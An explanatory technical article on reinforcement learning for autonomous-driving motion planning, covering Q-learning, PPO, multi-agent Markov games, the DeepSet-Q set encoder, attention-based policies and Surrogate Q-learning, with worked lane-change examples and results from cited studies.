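# How reinforcement learning for driving values and predicts the actions of other road users

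## Driving as a learning problem with many drivers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward over time. Researchers in automated driving apply it mainly to motion planning, which includes deciding when to change lanes, how hard to brake, and whether to take a gap at a merge. The main alternative, imitation learning, copies recorded human driving. A reinforcement-learning system instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards calculated with a formula its designers wrote. It can therefore find ways of driving that nobody demonstrated, including bad ones that the formula does not penalise.

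*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of this work has a single learner. This is the ego vehicle, the one whose decisions the system is meant to make, and everything else on the road is treated as its surroundings. But the other cars also have drivers, who want to get somewhere and respond to what the ego vehicle does. A smaller body of work applies the learned model to those drivers as well, to rate or predict their actions, or to control their cars in simulation.

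### State, action, reward and value

Reinforcement learning usually models the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function returns a number r. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

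Highway lane changing makes a compact example. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, built the state from the ego vehicle's speed, the availability of lanes to its left and right, and the relative distance, speed and lane of every vehicle within sensor range. (The number of such vehicles keeps changing, so the network needs a set encoder, a part that turns a list of any length into a representation that ignores the order of the list.) Every two seconds the agent picks one of three actions: keep the lane, move left, or move right. A conventional controller handles acceleration, and a safety module, a hand-written check, overrides any unsafe lane change and keeps the car in its lane. The reward is

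r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p

where v is the car's speed and p is 0.01 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. A car at its desired speed that stays in its lane earns 1, the most it can get. The formula has no term for the inconvenience a lane change causes to anyone else; Huegle and colleagues left out cooperativeness for the sake of simplicity.

A policy, written π, maps the state to an action or to probabilities of actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9 and two-second steps, a reward twenty seconds away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

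The state value V(s) is the expected return from a situation before the agent has picked an action. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return after taking action a in that situation and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can compare the Q-values of the three actions and take the action with the largest.

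### One lane change in numbers

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. It rests on the Bellman equation, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain by a simple thought: if the agent already knew the best value obtainable from the next state, the value of the present action would be the reward it brings plus that next value, discounted. After each observed step the algorithm therefore computes a target,

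y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent in the next state, and it shifts the old estimate of Q(s, a) some of the way toward y.

Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 18 metres per second behind a truck, wants to do 24, and moves left. Take γ = 0.9. The reward for this step is 1 − 6/24 − 0.01 = 0.74. Two seconds later the car is in the left lane with open road ahead, and the current estimates for that new state are 8.6 for keeping the lane, 8.2 for moving left again and 7.8 for going back to the right. The largest is 8.6, so

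y = 0.74 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 8.48.

If the old estimate for moving left was 8.0, it was 0.48 too low, and the update raises it by a fraction of that gap. For comparison, a car that follows the truck forever earns 0.75 at each step, which gives a discounted sum of 0.75 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.5. Changing lanes lowers the immediate reward by 0.01 but raises the discounted sum by nearly one point.

The 8.6 is an estimate from the model being trained. Early in training it may be badly wrong, and the error passes into every target computed from it. Only the rewards tie the estimates to anything outside the model, and their influence spreads backwards step by step over many updates.

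### Old data and fresh data

A table of Q-values works for small problems, but traffic has far too many possible states. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the state and outputs one value per action. They trained it on seven Atari video games. They stored each step's state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, and the network learned from random samples of the last million frames. Replay lets the network reuse each experience in many updates. Random sampling also breaks up runs of consecutive moments, which closely resemble each other, and weakens a feedback loop in which an agent that currently favours moving left collects mostly data from the left and then learns mostly from that data.

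A buffer holds actions that older versions of the agent chose, so replay needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from behaviour other than its own current behaviour. Q-learning is off-policy because its target is computed from the best next action, regardless of which action the driver in the data took next. This let Huegle and colleagues train their networks without any further driving, on 500,000 stored steps from an agent that changed lanes at random whenever it could. In principle, the data could also come from a human or from another car.

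Mnih and colleagues note that Q-learning with a nonlinear network can diverge. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with fixed datasets, where the learned policy drifts toward states and actions that the data hardly cover and the value estimates there become unreliable. For example, if no driver in the data ever moved right in front of a fast-approaching car, the network has to extrapolate the value of doing so.

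On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. The most common in driving is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. PPO trains two functions together. The actor is the policy itself and gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the state value, which serves as a baseline for judging the actor's choices. The advantage is an action's estimated return minus this baseline. In the lane-change example, if the critic's estimate for the situation behind the truck is 8.2, the one-step estimate of the advantage of moving left is 8.48 − 8.2 = 0.28. A positive advantage means that the action did better than the policy's average, and training makes that action more likely.

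It is hard to know how much more likely to make an action, because the estimate comes from a limited batch of data and a large step can wreck the policy. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding change once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. An actor that moved left with probability 0.30 gains nothing further in that round from going above 0.36. The actor then drives again to collect a fresh batch for the next update. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, though the negative average is due to a very bad score on one task.

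Huegle and colleagues tried PPO for lane changes but gave it up because it needed more training and was hard to apply to real driving. Li and colleagues, however, list it among the dominant methods in recent work on driving. The supply of data largely explains both. PPO discards its data after one round of updates, which would be wasteful on a real motorway, where a test driver makes few lane changes in an hour. Some recent simulators can easily replace the discarded data because they produce more than a million steps a second.

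### When the other vehicles decide too

The target of 8.48 holds only if the left lane stays clear, which depends partly on the driver coming up from behind in that lane. Suppose this driver makes room 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the ego vehicle has to brake hard and ends up in a state worth only 7.0. The target in the bad case is 0.74 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.04. Over many attempts, Q-learning averages the two targets to 0.8 × 8.48 + 0.2 × 7.04, or about 8.19, which still makes moving left the better choice.

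An MDP deals with other drivers in just this way, by folding them into the transition probabilities. Written out, the probability of the next state given the ego vehicle's action is a sum over everything the others might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_others(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b stands for the other road users' actions and π_others for their habits. An MDP can include others who react to the ego vehicle, such as a driver who brakes whenever someone cuts in, but it can't account for changes in their habits. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) describes other agents in an MDP as "fixed in their behavior" and proposes a broader model from game theory.

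In a Markov game, each participant has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on everyone's actions together. One car's best policy therefore depends on the policies of the other drivers. Littman's test case was a game between two players with exactly opposed goals, in which the best policy chose some actions at random. Two drivers who meet at a merge have only partly opposed interests, because both want to avoid a crash but each would also like to go first. The usual solution to a Markov game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no participant can gain by changing its own policy alone.

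Finding one by learning is harder than the definition suggests. The simplest approach runs Q-learning separately for each car and treats the other cars as part of its environment. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) list non-stationary transitions and rewards as a drawback, since the rules each learner is trying to discover keep changing. In the example, suppose the driver behind is also learning and finds that closing the gap earns more reward. The chance of getting in falls from 80 to 30 per cent, and the value of moving left falls to 0.3 × 8.48 + 0.7 × 7.04, or about 7.47. That is just under the 7.5 for staying behind the truck, so the ego vehicle stops changing lanes. With nobody cutting in, the driver behind has no reason to close gaps and may stop doing so. Each estimate was right when the learner made it, but the other driver then adapted. A replay buffer makes the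 problem worse because the learner keeps training on past encounters with drivers whose behaviour has since changed.

Yan and Liu (2026) explain in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a general Markov game may have no equilibrium without randomised choices. Learning may also never settle if every car follows its own gradient. A Markov potential game guarantees that such an equilibrium exists and that the learning settles. In this kind of game, a single function rises by exactly as much as any one car gains from changing its own policy. The simplest condition that Yan and Liu prove sufficient is that each car's reward and motion depend only on its own state and action, which means the cars don't interact. They also give conditions that allow for collision avoidance and apply these to forced merging on a highway, though not every sensible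 set of driving rewards will satisfy them.

Even if learning converges, it may converge on the wrong behaviour. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that "I yield, you go" and "you yield, I go" can both be equilibria at a merge. Each is a workable convention for deciding who goes first, but it is safe only if both drivers follow it. The reward does not necessarily favour the convention that human drivers use.

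Several training methods are common in practice, although the theory lags behind. One gives the critic access to every car's state and action during training, which makes its estimates more stable, while each actor receives only its own car's observations. In self-play, current or earlier copies of the policy control the other road users, so they improve along with the learner. Designers often combine self-play with a shared policy, in which several road users have the same network weights but each acts on its own observations. In large systems such as Gigaflow, a single policy controls every road user.

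A real car controls only itself and has no access to the intentions of the drivers around it. Rahmani and colleagues observe that a policy trained as a lone agent matches that situation closely, which is a solid argument for the single-learner view. However, if the simulated traffic in training behaves differently from real traffic, the policy will be suited to the wrong transition probabilities.

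### Scoring, predicting and choosing another driver's action

A learned model can be put to three different uses on another driver, and discussions of "modelling other agents" often run them together.

Scoring means judging an action that the other driver has taken, or might take, by some measure of value. *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2020) uses the ego vehicle's own reward as the measure. When a nearby car changes lanes, the system works out what reward the ego vehicle would have received for that manoeuvre in the same position, and uses the result as training data. The calculation ignores the other driver's aims, so a lorry driver who is content to drive at 80 kilometres an hour gets a poor score for it but will keep driving at that speed.

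A prediction is a forecast of what the driver will do, and it is checked against the recorded outcome. A typical predictor takes the map and the past few seconds of a car's movement, and returns several possible future paths with a probability for each. The probabilities don't measure whether a path is a good choice, so an accurate model will predict tailgating for a driver who is likely to tailgate.

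A policy can choose another car's actions only in a simulator, where its output becomes that car's next movement. The simulated car carries out whatever action is chosen, so the action cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, but it can be unlike anything a person would do. An ego vehicle that trains in such traffic learns to expect that behavior.

A system may do any one of these without the others, and moving from one to another always requires an extra assumption. Using the highest-scoring action to forecast what another driver will do assumes that the driver shares the ego vehicle's goals and pursues them well. A simulator can also use forecasts to choose actions, by running a predictor at every time step and moving the car along the predicted path. Rahmani and colleagues warn that the predictor then works as a driving policy without having been trained as one. It was trained only on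 real traffic, so it never had to recover from its own small mistakes, which can accumulate in simulation. Conversely, a policy that drives simulated cars safely may forecast human drivers poorly, because safe driving differs from typical driving.

### Simulators and tests

Published results depend heavily on where the researchers ran the experiment and on what controlled the other vehicles. A few environments, datasets and kinds of traffic recur:

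- SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source simulator for traffic on large road networks, which moves its vehicles by hand-written rules. Huegle and colleagues used it for a three-lane circular highway one kilometre long.
- CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator that renders camera, radar and laser-scanner data, along with weather, pedestrians and traffic lights. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, single it out for realism.
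- nuPlan is a benchmark for planning systems based on 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Its score combines progress, safety, comfort and obedience to speed limits.
- Waymax is a fast simulator without camera images. It starts from recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, more than 570 hours of traffic that the self-driving company Waymo recorded in six US cities.
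- The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) ranks simulated road users by realism. Each entry generates 32 versions of how a scene might continue, and the score reflects how probable the real continuation is under them, in speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road.
- IDM traffic consists of cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that accelerates toward a desired speed and brakes as the gap to the car in front closes.
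- Human replay makes the other road users repeat recorded human trajectories, whatever the ego vehicle does.

The ego vehicle cannot negotiate with other cars in either IDM traffic or human replay. In replay, if the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may drive into it, and the test counts a collision that an attentive human would have avoided. IDM cars do respond, but only to the vehicle ahead, and so predictably that a policy can exploit them. For example, it may learn that cutting in is always safe because the car behind always brakes. Rahmani and colleagues add that the simplest test, comparing a planned path with a recorded one, cannot reveal such faults, since a model may stay close to the recording and still drive unsafely once other road users respond.

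## DeepSet-Q: reading a variable number of nearby vehicles

A lane-change agent may have three cars in sensor range at one moment and fourteen a minute later. A standard neural network can't process both lists, because its first layer has separate weights for each input and so requires a fixed number of inputs. Huegle and colleagues dealt with this in their highway agent by putting a set encoder in front of a deep Q-network, a combination they named DeepSet-Q. Several policies that now control crowds of simulated road users encode their surroundings in nearly the same way.

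### What the older inputs lose

The easiest workaround is to list only the n nearest vehicles, but this can leave out relevant ones. In an example from Huegle and colleagues, the list holds two vehicles, so the network receives no information about a third and a fourth car that are within sensor range and relevant to the choice of lane.

A relational grid fills its slots by position instead, with a set number of leaders and followers in the ego vehicle's lane and in the lanes beside it. If the grid covers one lane on each side, it omits a car two lanes to the right, even when that car is about to move into the ego vehicle's target lane. The grid in the experiments held two leaders and two followers in each of five lanes, or 20 cars. Empty slots still had to contain numbers, so Huegle and colleagues filled each one with an imaginary car at the edge of sensor range, driving at the ego vehicle's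 speed. They also tried a grid with 42 slots, but its results varied too much from run to run.

An occupancy grid is a coarse picture of the road from above. An empty cell holds a zero, and a cell with a vehicle in it holds a number based on that vehicle's relative speed. A convolutional neural network (CNN), commonly used for images, then processes the grid. Large cells make vehicle positions less precise, but small cells waste computation on empty road. The grid also covers only a limited area. In the experiments, it was 80 cells long and five lanes wide with the ego vehicle in the middle, so when the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane of a five-lane road, the grid leaves out the two rightmost lanes.

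A recurrent network can handle a list of any length because it reads one vehicle at a time and updates an internal memory. But its output depends on the order of reading, and the cars around a vehicle have no natural order. Set2Set removes this dependence. It goes over the whole list several times, and on each pass it compares its memory with every car and stores a weighted average of the cars' features. Huegle and colleagues adapted Set2Set into an agent called Set2Set-Q to compare with their own design. Recurrent networks tend to be hard to train, and Set2Set-Q was too.

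### One small network for every car

What the agent needs is a function that accepts any number of vehicles and is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives the same result for every ordering of the list:

f(x₁, …, x_M) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(M)) for every reordering π.

DeepSet-Q gets there in three steps. First, a small network φ processes each vehicle separately. It has the same weights for every vehicle, so a car's place in the list makes no difference to its encoding. The input for each vehicle is its relative distance, as a fraction of the 80-metre sensor range, and its relative speed and lane. Next, the agent adds up the encodings. A sum of ten vectors is as long as a sum of two, and it doesn't depend on their order. A second network, ρ, then turns the sum into a description of the traffic:

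Ψ(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x_j) ).

The last part, the Q-module, receives this description together with the ego vehicle's own features, x_ego, and returns an action value for each possible action:

Q(s, a) = Q-module([Ψ(X), x_ego], a).

If no car is in range, the agent skips φ and gives ρ a vector of zeros.

Suppose three vehicles are in range. A truck is 24 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. In the left lane, one car is 40 metres behind and another is 72 metres ahead. As fractions of the sensor range, these distances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Let φ return two numbers, the closeness of the vehicle (1 minus the fraction) if it is in the ego lane, and its closeness if it is in the left lane. This toy φ ignores speed. The encodings are

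truck: (0.7, 0)
car behind on the left: (0, 0.5)
car ahead on the left: (0, 0.1)

and their sum is (0.7, 0.6). Let ρ subtract the second number from the first, which gives 0.1 and means that the left lane is slightly emptier. The ego vehicle is doing 20 metres per second and has a lane to its left. Let the Q-module value keeping the lane at 0.4 times the speed, or 8.0, and add twice the output of ρ for moving left, which makes 8.2. The agent moves left. With the two cars listed first and the truck last, the sum is still (0.7, 0.6) and so is everything after it. A trained network finds its own φ and ρ, and their outputs seldom have such tidy meanings.

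Three vehicles can be listed in six orders, and fourteen in about 87 billion. An ordinary network would have to learn from the data that every order describes the same traffic. Sharing φ also makes better use of each example. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this architecture, shows that the training signal for φ is a sum over all the items in the set, so a single moment with ten cars in range trains φ on all ten.

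Summing the vectors for individual cars places little restriction on the functions a network can represent. If the items come from a countable set, every permutation-invariant function has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)) for some φ and ρ. Distances and speeds vary continuously, and for them *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives the slightly weaker result that, with a fixed number of items, the formula can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function as closely as desired. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) found that the length of φ's output also matters, because different large sets can produce the same sum if the vectors are too short. DeepSet-Q's φ returns 80 numbers per car, several times the number of cars usually in range. These theorems establish only that a suitable φ and ρ exist, and training still has to find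 them.

### Sum or maximum

A designer can replace the sum with another operation that ignores order, usually the maximum, which keeps the largest value in each position of the vector. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) treats the choice of operation as a design decision in its own right.

A fourth vehicle now appears 40 metres ahead in the left lane, with the encoding (0, 0.5). The sum rises to (0.7, 1.1), ρ returns −0.4, and the value of moving left falls from 8.2 to 7.2, so the agent stays in its lane. If the network took the maximum instead of the sum, the pooled vector would stay at (0.7, 0.5), because another car on the left already has a second component of 0.5. The value of moving left would stay at 8.4, and the agent would move into the left lane even though it had become more crowded.

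A maximum can do better if φ has more outputs, for instance one for cars ahead on the left and another for cars behind. But each number in the pooled vector comes from a single car, so a vector of 64 numbers can hold information about at most 64 cars. A sum, however, tends to grow with traffic, so in a jam ρ may receive larger numbers than it did in training, while a maximum stays within the range that single cars produce.

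### The highway experiment of 2019

Huegle and colleagues compared the relational grid, the occupancy grid, Set2Set and Deep Sets on their simulated three-lane ring road. All four agents learned from the same 500,000 stored steps, recorded with 30 to 60 vehicles on the road. The other drivers were of four types, which differed in top speed and willingness to cooperate. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried 20 configurations for each type of input. They then trained each agent ten times and tested it in 260 scenarios, 20 for each traffic level from 30 to 90 vehicles in steps of five.

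They repeated the training with a second set of 500,000 steps, none of which had more than six vehicles in sensor range. The table gives the mean return and its standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Input | All traffic, 30 vehicles | All traffic, 90 vehicles | At most six in range, 30 vehicles | At most six in range, 90 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational grid | 201.6 ± 7.2 | 121.2 ± 4.8 | 187.3 ± 10.3 | 113.4 ± 5.4 |
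| Occupancy grid | 203.2 ± 4.2 | 123.9 ± 1.7 | 179.6 ± 19.2 | 106.6 ± 5.4 |
| Set2Set | 165.0 ± 27.2 | 110.0 ± 8.9 | 150.1 ± 21.6 | 103.6 ± 6.2 |
| Deep Sets | 215.5 ± 1.6 | 126.7 ± 4.1 | 213.9 ± 2.0 | 117.1 ± 6.7 |

Deep Sets had the highest mean in every column. In light traffic its lead over the occupancy grid was about 12 points, large compared with the spread between runs. At 90 vehicles the lead shrank to less than 3 points, which is within that spread. Huegle and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the lack of room to manoeuvre in dense traffic, where better decisions gain little. The returns do not measure safety, which the safety module handled for every agent.

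The restricted training data made a bigger difference. With vehicles spread evenly around the ring, about five would be in range when there were 30 in total, and about fourteen when there were 90. After training on at most six vehicles, Deep Sets lost less than 1 per cent of its return at 30 vehicles, while the relational grid lost 7 per cent and the occupancy grid 12. At 90 vehicles Deep Sets still scored highest, but it lost nearly 8 per cent of its return, a slightly larger share than the relational grid lost. This may be partly because the sum in Deep Sets grows as more vehicles come into range.

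Set2Set ignores input order, as Deep Sets does, but it came last throughout. Permutation invariance alone therefore does not explain the success of Deep Sets, and ease of training probably matters at least as much.

Huegle and colleagues also tested the agents under two conditions absent from the training data. On a five-lane road, agents using an occupancy grid adapted less well to heavy traffic than those using Deep Sets, perhaps because the grid cut off the outermost lanes. Random errors in the measured distances and speeds had little effect on DeepSet-Q's performance, though the test assumed that the sensors always placed each car in the correct lane.

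### Other objects, and cars that affect each other

DeepSet-Q accepts a single list of similar objects. Roads also have lanes that begin and end, and the features of a lane have little in common with those of a car. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, therefore gave each type of object its own encoder. If there are K types, the description of the scene becomes

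Ψ(X₁, …, X_K) = ρ( Σ_k Σ φ_k(x) ),

where the inner sum runs over all objects x of type k. The encoders share their last layer, so that cars and lanes end up in a common format before the addition. This is Deep Scene-Sets.

The test road was again a ring, now with an extra fast lane along half of its length, and the agent received information about each change in the lane layout 200 metres in advance. It spent 39.0 per cent of its driving time in the fast lane, which SUMO's rule-based driver rarely used. An agent whose input covered only its own lane and the two beside it was much slower, since it often had no information about the fast lane. A plain Deep Sets agent with a fixed list of every lane, padded with dummy values, did about as well as Deep Scene-Sets. On this road, the benefit came from including all the lanes, and a variable-length list was just a more convenient way to include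 them.

Relations between cars are a harder problem. In DeepSet-Q, φ encodes each car without reference to any other. If a fast car is closing on a slow truck, and is likely to pull out in front of the ego vehicle, ρ has to work this out from the sum. Graph-Q, from the same work, adds a step before the sum. It connects each car to the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side, up to six neighbours in total. Every car's encoding h_i then becomes a mixture of its own and its neighbours' encodings:

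h_i′ = σ( W Σ_j a_ij h_j ).

The weights a_ij are larger for closer neighbours, W is a learned matrix, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The sum, ρ and the Q-module follow as before. Connecting every car to every other would have taken too much computation.

Graph-Q beat DeepSet-Q on the three-lane ring except in very light traffic. With 90 cars, the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0011). Graph-Q's advantage over a network limited to the six cars around the ego vehicle is less certain (p = 0.0848). Connecting only the ego vehicle to its neighbours worked almost as well as connecting all the cars, so most of the useful interactions apparently involved the ego vehicle. On the road with fast lanes, Graph-Q did slightly worse than DeepSet-Q's simple sum.

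### Attention and what it costs

Graph-Q relies on a hand-written rule to decide which cars are connected. Attention lets the network learn how much each car should matter to each other car. *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (2022) explains the mechanism for policies that deal with several objects. From each encoded object, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of object i with the key of every object j, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

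w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m).

The new encoding of object i is the average of all the values, weighted this way. In practice the network usually scales the scores before computing the weights. Without scaling, if the ego vehicle's query scores 2 against the truck ahead, 1 against the car approaching on the left and 0 against the distant car, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same vehicles may get quite different weights in other traffic.

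A Transformer stacks several such layers and applies a small network to each object between them. If the objects carry no marker of their position in the list, each layer is permutation-equivariant, meaning that it returns one output per object and that reordering the objects reorders the outputs in the same way. A final step combines these outputs into one vector. Because attention takes averages, it can lose information about the number of cars, much as a maximum does, so a list of ten identical cars gives the same result as a list with just one of them.

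The main disadvantage of attention is the amount of computation it needs. Doubling the number of objects doubles the work in Deep Sets, which runs φ once per object, but quadruples the comparisons in full attention, which compares all pairs. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a Deep Sets policy and a Transformer on up to 63 nearby objects and 200 pieces of road, which makes about 69,000 pairs per attention layer. The networks had 596,000 and 638,000 weights respectively, and each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor of the same model. In that time the Deep Sets policy collected 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer 57, though the Transformer completed more of the test routes.

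Simulating many cars creates another source of repeated work, because most policies that control them describe the scene from each car's viewpoint in turn. With 50 cars and 50 time steps, the encoder processes a lane marking near all of them 2,500 times. A single coordinate system for the whole scene avoids this, but the network may then not recognize a familiar junction after a rotation.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) gives every car and every piece of road its own coordinate system. The model encodes the lane markings once per simulation and each car once per time step. When a car has to act, a small network adjusts the stored encodings for their distance, direction and heading relative to that car. The model then attends only to what lies within 50 metres of the car, which limits the number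 of comparisons.

The researchers trained this model on recorded traffic, rewarding it for driving that a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. Compared with an older attention model that encodes the scene separately for each car, a version with 60,000 weights took up to 64.71 per cent less time to train on one dataset and 72.98 per cent less on another. Part of the saving comes from its smaller size, since the older model had 146,000 weights. The full version, with 430,000 weights, took about as long to train as the older model on the first dataset but caused fewer collisions. In parallel simulation, the new design processed up to 11.9 times as many car decisions per second as the slower of two conventional models, and nearly six times as many as the faster one. Its time for a single step stayed almost constant as the number of cars grew.

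### What shared policies use

Despite these advances in attention, several of the largest self-play systems still use Deep Sets. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses it for Gigaflow, which simulates up to 150 road users per world. Separate small networks encode other road users, lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the policy takes the maximum within each group. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with about 650,000 weights, and adds a recurrent layer after pooling so that the policy can use information from earlier moments. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) also takes a maximum over encoded road elements and road users, plus a learned offset. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shares the encoders for roads, signals and nearby road users among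 cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and gives each type its own memory and output layers.

DeepSet-Q was meant to remove the limit on the number of vehicles, but these systems have brought it back. Gigaflow's policy receives the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres during training, and the policy of Cornelisse and colleagues receives the 31 nearest within 50 metres. Both pad the list when there are fewer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept Gigaflow's number low partly to get the policy used to incomplete information.

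This limit is less rigid than the one in an ordinary n-nearest list. Every vehicle passes through the same encoder, so a longer list needs no new weights, and Gigaflow's users can raise the limit after training. Taking the maximum probably helps, because the pooled values stay within the range of a single car's encoding even with 60 cars, whereas a sum could exceed it.

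## Surrogate Q-learning: scoring every driver's action with the car's own reward

DeepSet-Q encodes every vehicle in sensor range but learns only from the ego vehicle's actions. Each stored step contains the ego vehicle's action and reward, and includes the other vehicles only to describe the traffic. On the simulated highway, an average of twelve other vehicles were in range, so the agent did not use about twelve actions for each one it learned from.

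Lane changes are easy to collect in a simulator, where an agent can make them at random, as in the 2019 study, but a test driver on a real motorway can't do that. Huegle and colleagues compared a simulated driver who changed lanes as often as possible, in 20 per cent of steps, with a more realistic one who changed lanes in 5 per cent. At those rates, the realistic driver needs about four times as many hours to make the same number of lane changes.

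Surrogate Q-learning, a 2020 method, treats other drivers' actions as if the ego vehicle had taken them. When a car ahead pulls out to overtake, the system calculates the reward the ego vehicle would have received for that manoeuvre in that position. It then trains the ego vehicle's Q-function on the result, so the function can learn about lane changes the ego vehicle never made.

### A reward and a target for every vehicle

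The participants in a scene are the ego vehicle and the N other vehicles within its sensor range. A scene s is a list of their feature vectors, [x_ego, x₁, …, x_N]. An ordinary replay buffer stores one action and one reward with each scene, whereas Surrogate Q-learning stores a list of each:

a = [a_ego, a₁, …, a_N]

r = [r_ego, r₁, …, r_N].

All participants have the ego vehicle's three actions. The system detects a lane change by comparing a vehicle's lane number in two consecutive steps. It then calculates the reward of participant p with the formula from DeepSet-Q,

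r_p = 1 − |v_p − v_desired| / v_desired − p_lc,

where v_p is that participant's speed and p_lc is again the penalty of 0.01 for a lane change. The desired speed is always the ego vehicle's, whatever speed the other driver would like to do.

The target for participant p is

y_p = r_p + γ max Q′(s′, a′ | p),

where s′ is the next scene and the maximum runs over the three actions a′. Q′ is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the Q-network that keeps the targets from jumping about during training. Training then minimises the squared errors, added up over all participants in all the sampled scenes:

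loss = Σ_scenes Σ_p ( y_p − Q(s, a_p | p) )².

A single set of weights produces all these values, and p only tells the network whose position to evaluate.

Because Q-learning is off-policy, the target does not depend on what the other driver did next. So a driver who overtakes and then drives slowly in the left lane can still provide a useful example of overtaking.

Multi-agent learning usually aims to raise the returns of several agents together. For instance, *Mix Q-learning for Lane Changing* (2024) combines individual Q-networks with a global one to get vehicles to cooperate. Surrogate Q-learning instead aims to raise only the ego vehicle's return, and uses the other drivers only as a source of experience.

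### Three vehicles, worked through

Suppose three vehicles are in the middle lane of a motorway. The ego vehicle wants to do 24 metres per second. A car is 25 metres ahead of it, and a truck is 20 metres ahead of the car. During the next two seconds the car pulls into the left lane, and the other two stay where they are. Take γ = 0.9 again, with invented values for the network's estimates:

| Vehicle | Speed (m/s) | Observed action | Reward | Best value in next scene | Target | Old estimate | Error |
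|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 21.6 | Keep lane | 0.90 | 8.4 | 8.46 | 8.30 | 0.16 |
| Car | 19.2 | Move left | 0.79 | 8.7 | 8.62 | 8.10 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 18.0 | Keep lane | 0.75 | 7.7 | 7.68 | 7.70 | −0.02 |

The car's lane number has changed between the two scenes, so the system records its action as a move to the left. The car is travelling 4.8 metres per second below the ego vehicle's desired speed of 24, which reduces the reward by 4.8/24 = 0.2. The lane change subtracts another 0.01, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.79.

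For the car's new position in the left lane, the target network returns 8.7 for keeping the lane, 8.1 for moving left and 8.0 for moving right. The largest value gives the target,

y_car = 0.79 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.62.

The old estimate for pulling out was 8.10, which was 0.52 too low. The three squared errors add up to about 0.296, and the car's squared error makes up 91 per cent of that.

Ordinary Q-learning would have used only the ego vehicle's own action, and so learned only about keeping the lane. Surrogate Q-learning mainly learns here that pulling out from behind a truck has a higher value than the network had estimated. The same weights calculate the ego vehicle's values, so the network should also give a higher value to moving left when the ego vehicle itself catches up with a truck. The size of the increase depends on how similarly the network treats the two positions.

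### One network pass for the whole scene

Huegle and colleagues use a permutation-equivariant network, which returns the values for all the vehicles at once. Running DeepSet-Q separately for each vehicle instead would take thirteen passes for an average scene.

It summarises the scene as DeepSet-Q does, except that the sum now includes the ego vehicle. The network then joins this summary, Ψ(s), to the features of each vehicle in turn and passes the result to the Q-module:

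q_p = Q-module([Ψ(s), x_p]).

Each q_p has three values, one per action, so the scene with the car and the truck produces nine. If the truck comes first in the input, its three values come first in the output. The Q-module still processes every vehicle, but in parallel, and the network summarises the scene only once.

Vehicles enter and leave sensor range between one scene and the next, so the two scenes' vehicle lists can differ in length. During training, the system fills the gaps with dummy vehicles. It doesn't need them while driving because it doesn't use the next scene then.

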